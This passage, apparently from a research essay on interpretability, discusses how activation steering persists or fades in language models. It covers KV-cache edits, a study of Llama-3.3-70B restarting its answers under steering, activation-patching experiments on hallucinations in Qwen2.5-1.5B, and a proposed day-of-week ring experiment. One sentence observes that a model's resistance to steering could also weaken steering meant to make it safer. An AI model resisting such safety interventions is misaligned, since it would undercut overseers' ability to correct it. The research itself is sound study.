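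*Knowledge Packs* (2026) also describes steering with a single edit to the cache, but it edits only the values. Many models rotate their keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, and *Knowledge Packs* reports that this rotation makes adding vectors to keys destructive. Belitsky and colleagues were able to edit keys as well, perhaps because they took their vectors from the last token of a prompt and applied them at the corresponding place.

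### Written text can outlast the activation

Suppose a push to a model's activations makes it write "Wednesday" instead of "Monday", and half of the push disappears with each new token. After ten tokens, about a thousandth of it is left. But "Wednesday" is still in the text, so if the user asks about the following day, the model answers "Thursday". The push now affects the answer only through the text, so an unsteered model given the same text would answer the same way.

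Text can also undo the effect of steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday and technical topics while they pushed its activations towards an unrelated concept at every token. In one case, they asked how to calculate probability and steered towards body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability. The second attempt was much better, although it included a stray reference to Snell's law of optics.

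Such recoveries were rare. The model started again in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered responses, and the new attempt was better in about half of these, or 3.8 per cent of all steered responses. Four smaller models recovered in fewer than 1 per cent of responses. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. The count includes only recoveries that the model announced in words.

The steering continued throughout, so these recoveries differ from a state's return after a single push. The formula above implies that a simple well could not fully cancel such a constant push.

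McKenzie and colleagues ran two tests to find out how much the text explains. In the first, they gave an unsteered model the opening of an off-topic response. It started again in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model. About 95 per cent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50 per cent for the steered model. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and active steering makes the model less likely to restart or recover.

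The second test concerned what happens after a restart. For 447 successful recoveries, the team scored how relevant the text was under continued steering. The score was 8.7 with no earlier text to build on, 30.4 when the steered model continued from an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 for text that followed the model's own corrections. On-topic text thus accounts for a little under half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5.

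The remainder might come from an internal mechanism or from the wording of the correction. Part of it may also be a selection effect, since a response counted as a recovery only if its last attempt scored higher than its first, and the comparison passages did not have to meet that condition. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, so activations play some part. McKenzie and colleagues note that this kind of resistance could protect a model from hostile steering but also weaken steering meant to make it safer.

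*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026), a study of false answers, makes a stronger claim about attractors. Akarlar sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 28-layer model. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and two false answers. For example, it completed a sentence about the capital of Myanmar sometimes with "Naypyidaw" and sometimes with "Yangon".

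Akarlar then copied the activation at one layer and one token from a run that gave a false answer into a run that gave a correct one, and vice versa. Depending on the layer, a single copy turned a correct answer false in 54 to 88 per cent of trials, but turned a false answer correct in only 4 to 33 per cent. Copying the activations at four consecutive tokens at layer 20 raised the correction rate from 12.5 to 33.3 per cent. Akarlar concludes that false answers lie in a deep basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

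The numbers are too uncertain to establish this. Each rate comes from 24 trials, so the rise from 12.5 to 33.3 per cent means 8 successes instead of 3. For a single patch at layer 20, one token after the start, the three parts of the experiment gave 3, 5 and 7 successes. The corresponding corruption rate was 87.5 per cent in one part and 58.3 per cent in another.

The asymmetry between corrupting and correcting is larger, but it has simpler explanations. By the time of the patch, the model had usually written the first word that distinguished the two answers, so a patch meant to correct a false run had to override "Yangon" in the text. That does not explain why correct runs were so easy to corrupt, since their text contained the right word. But there are usually many wrong answers, and a patch that merely disrupts the correct one could produce one of them. The controls don't rule this out,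 because they all measured how often false answers became correct, not how often an unrelated activation would have made a correct answer false.

Akarlar also describes a preliminary test that removed a direction associated with false answers from the residual stream. The model rebuilt the signal within two or three steps. This could happen because the state returns to an attractor or because the model works out the same false answer again from the same prompt.

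### An experiment to separate the four predictions

None of these studies pushes the state once along a known ring and tracks the effect over later tokens while holding the text fixed. Such an experiment needs a value that changes during the text, because a push at the word "Monday" would last even if the model recomputed the day at each token. It would read the altered representation of "Monday" each time and get the wrong day.

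A suitable prompt might be "Today is Monday. A day passes. A day passes." The current day is then Wednesday, a word that does not appear in the prompt. The researcher would first look for a circle of points representing the current day at the last full stop, and check that swapping in the point for another day changes the model's immediate answer. If the answer does not change, the first premise is false there and the rest of the experiment would be uninformative.

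The researcher would then push the activation once, at one layer, and add more text, such as "A day passes", followed by a question about the current day. The pushed and unpushed runs must receive identical text, so that the change cannot persist through the text itself. Pushes along the circle should range from 5 to 60 degrees. Pushes of the same length towards the centre, away from it and out of the circle's plane would test whether the activation returns to the circle, and pushes in random directions would serve as controls.

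The researcher would compare the remaining displacement at each later layer and token with the distance between neighbouring days there. A small displacement rarely changes which day is most probable, so checking only the model's answer would usually miss it.

If the model carries its state forward on a neutral ring, a 10-degree push should still be about 10 degrees after several more days, and a 40-degree push about 40. If the ring has a well at each day, pushes below about 26 degrees should disappear and larger ones should end up at 51 degrees, one whole day ahead. If the model recomputes the day from the text, even the largest push should be gone at the next full stop. If there is no attractor, pushes off the circle should last or grow as often as pushes along it.

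If a push disappears, two further tests could help explain why. To test for a cause within one token, the researcher could hold the attention outputs fixed in the later layers, as Shinkle and Heimersheim did. If the push still fades, it does so without new information from other tokens. To test later tokens, the researcher could leave the activation alone and replace the cached keys and values of "Monday" with those of "Thursday" after the second day has passed. The model's next answer should move by three days if it recomputes the day, and stay the same if it passes on a stored day. The cached vectors of the words in between may already contain the old day, so the researcher would have to run this test both with and without replacing them too.

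Finally, the researcher could let both runs continue freely and give the pushed run's text to an unpushed model. If that model continues the same way, the text alone is enough to explain why the change lasted.
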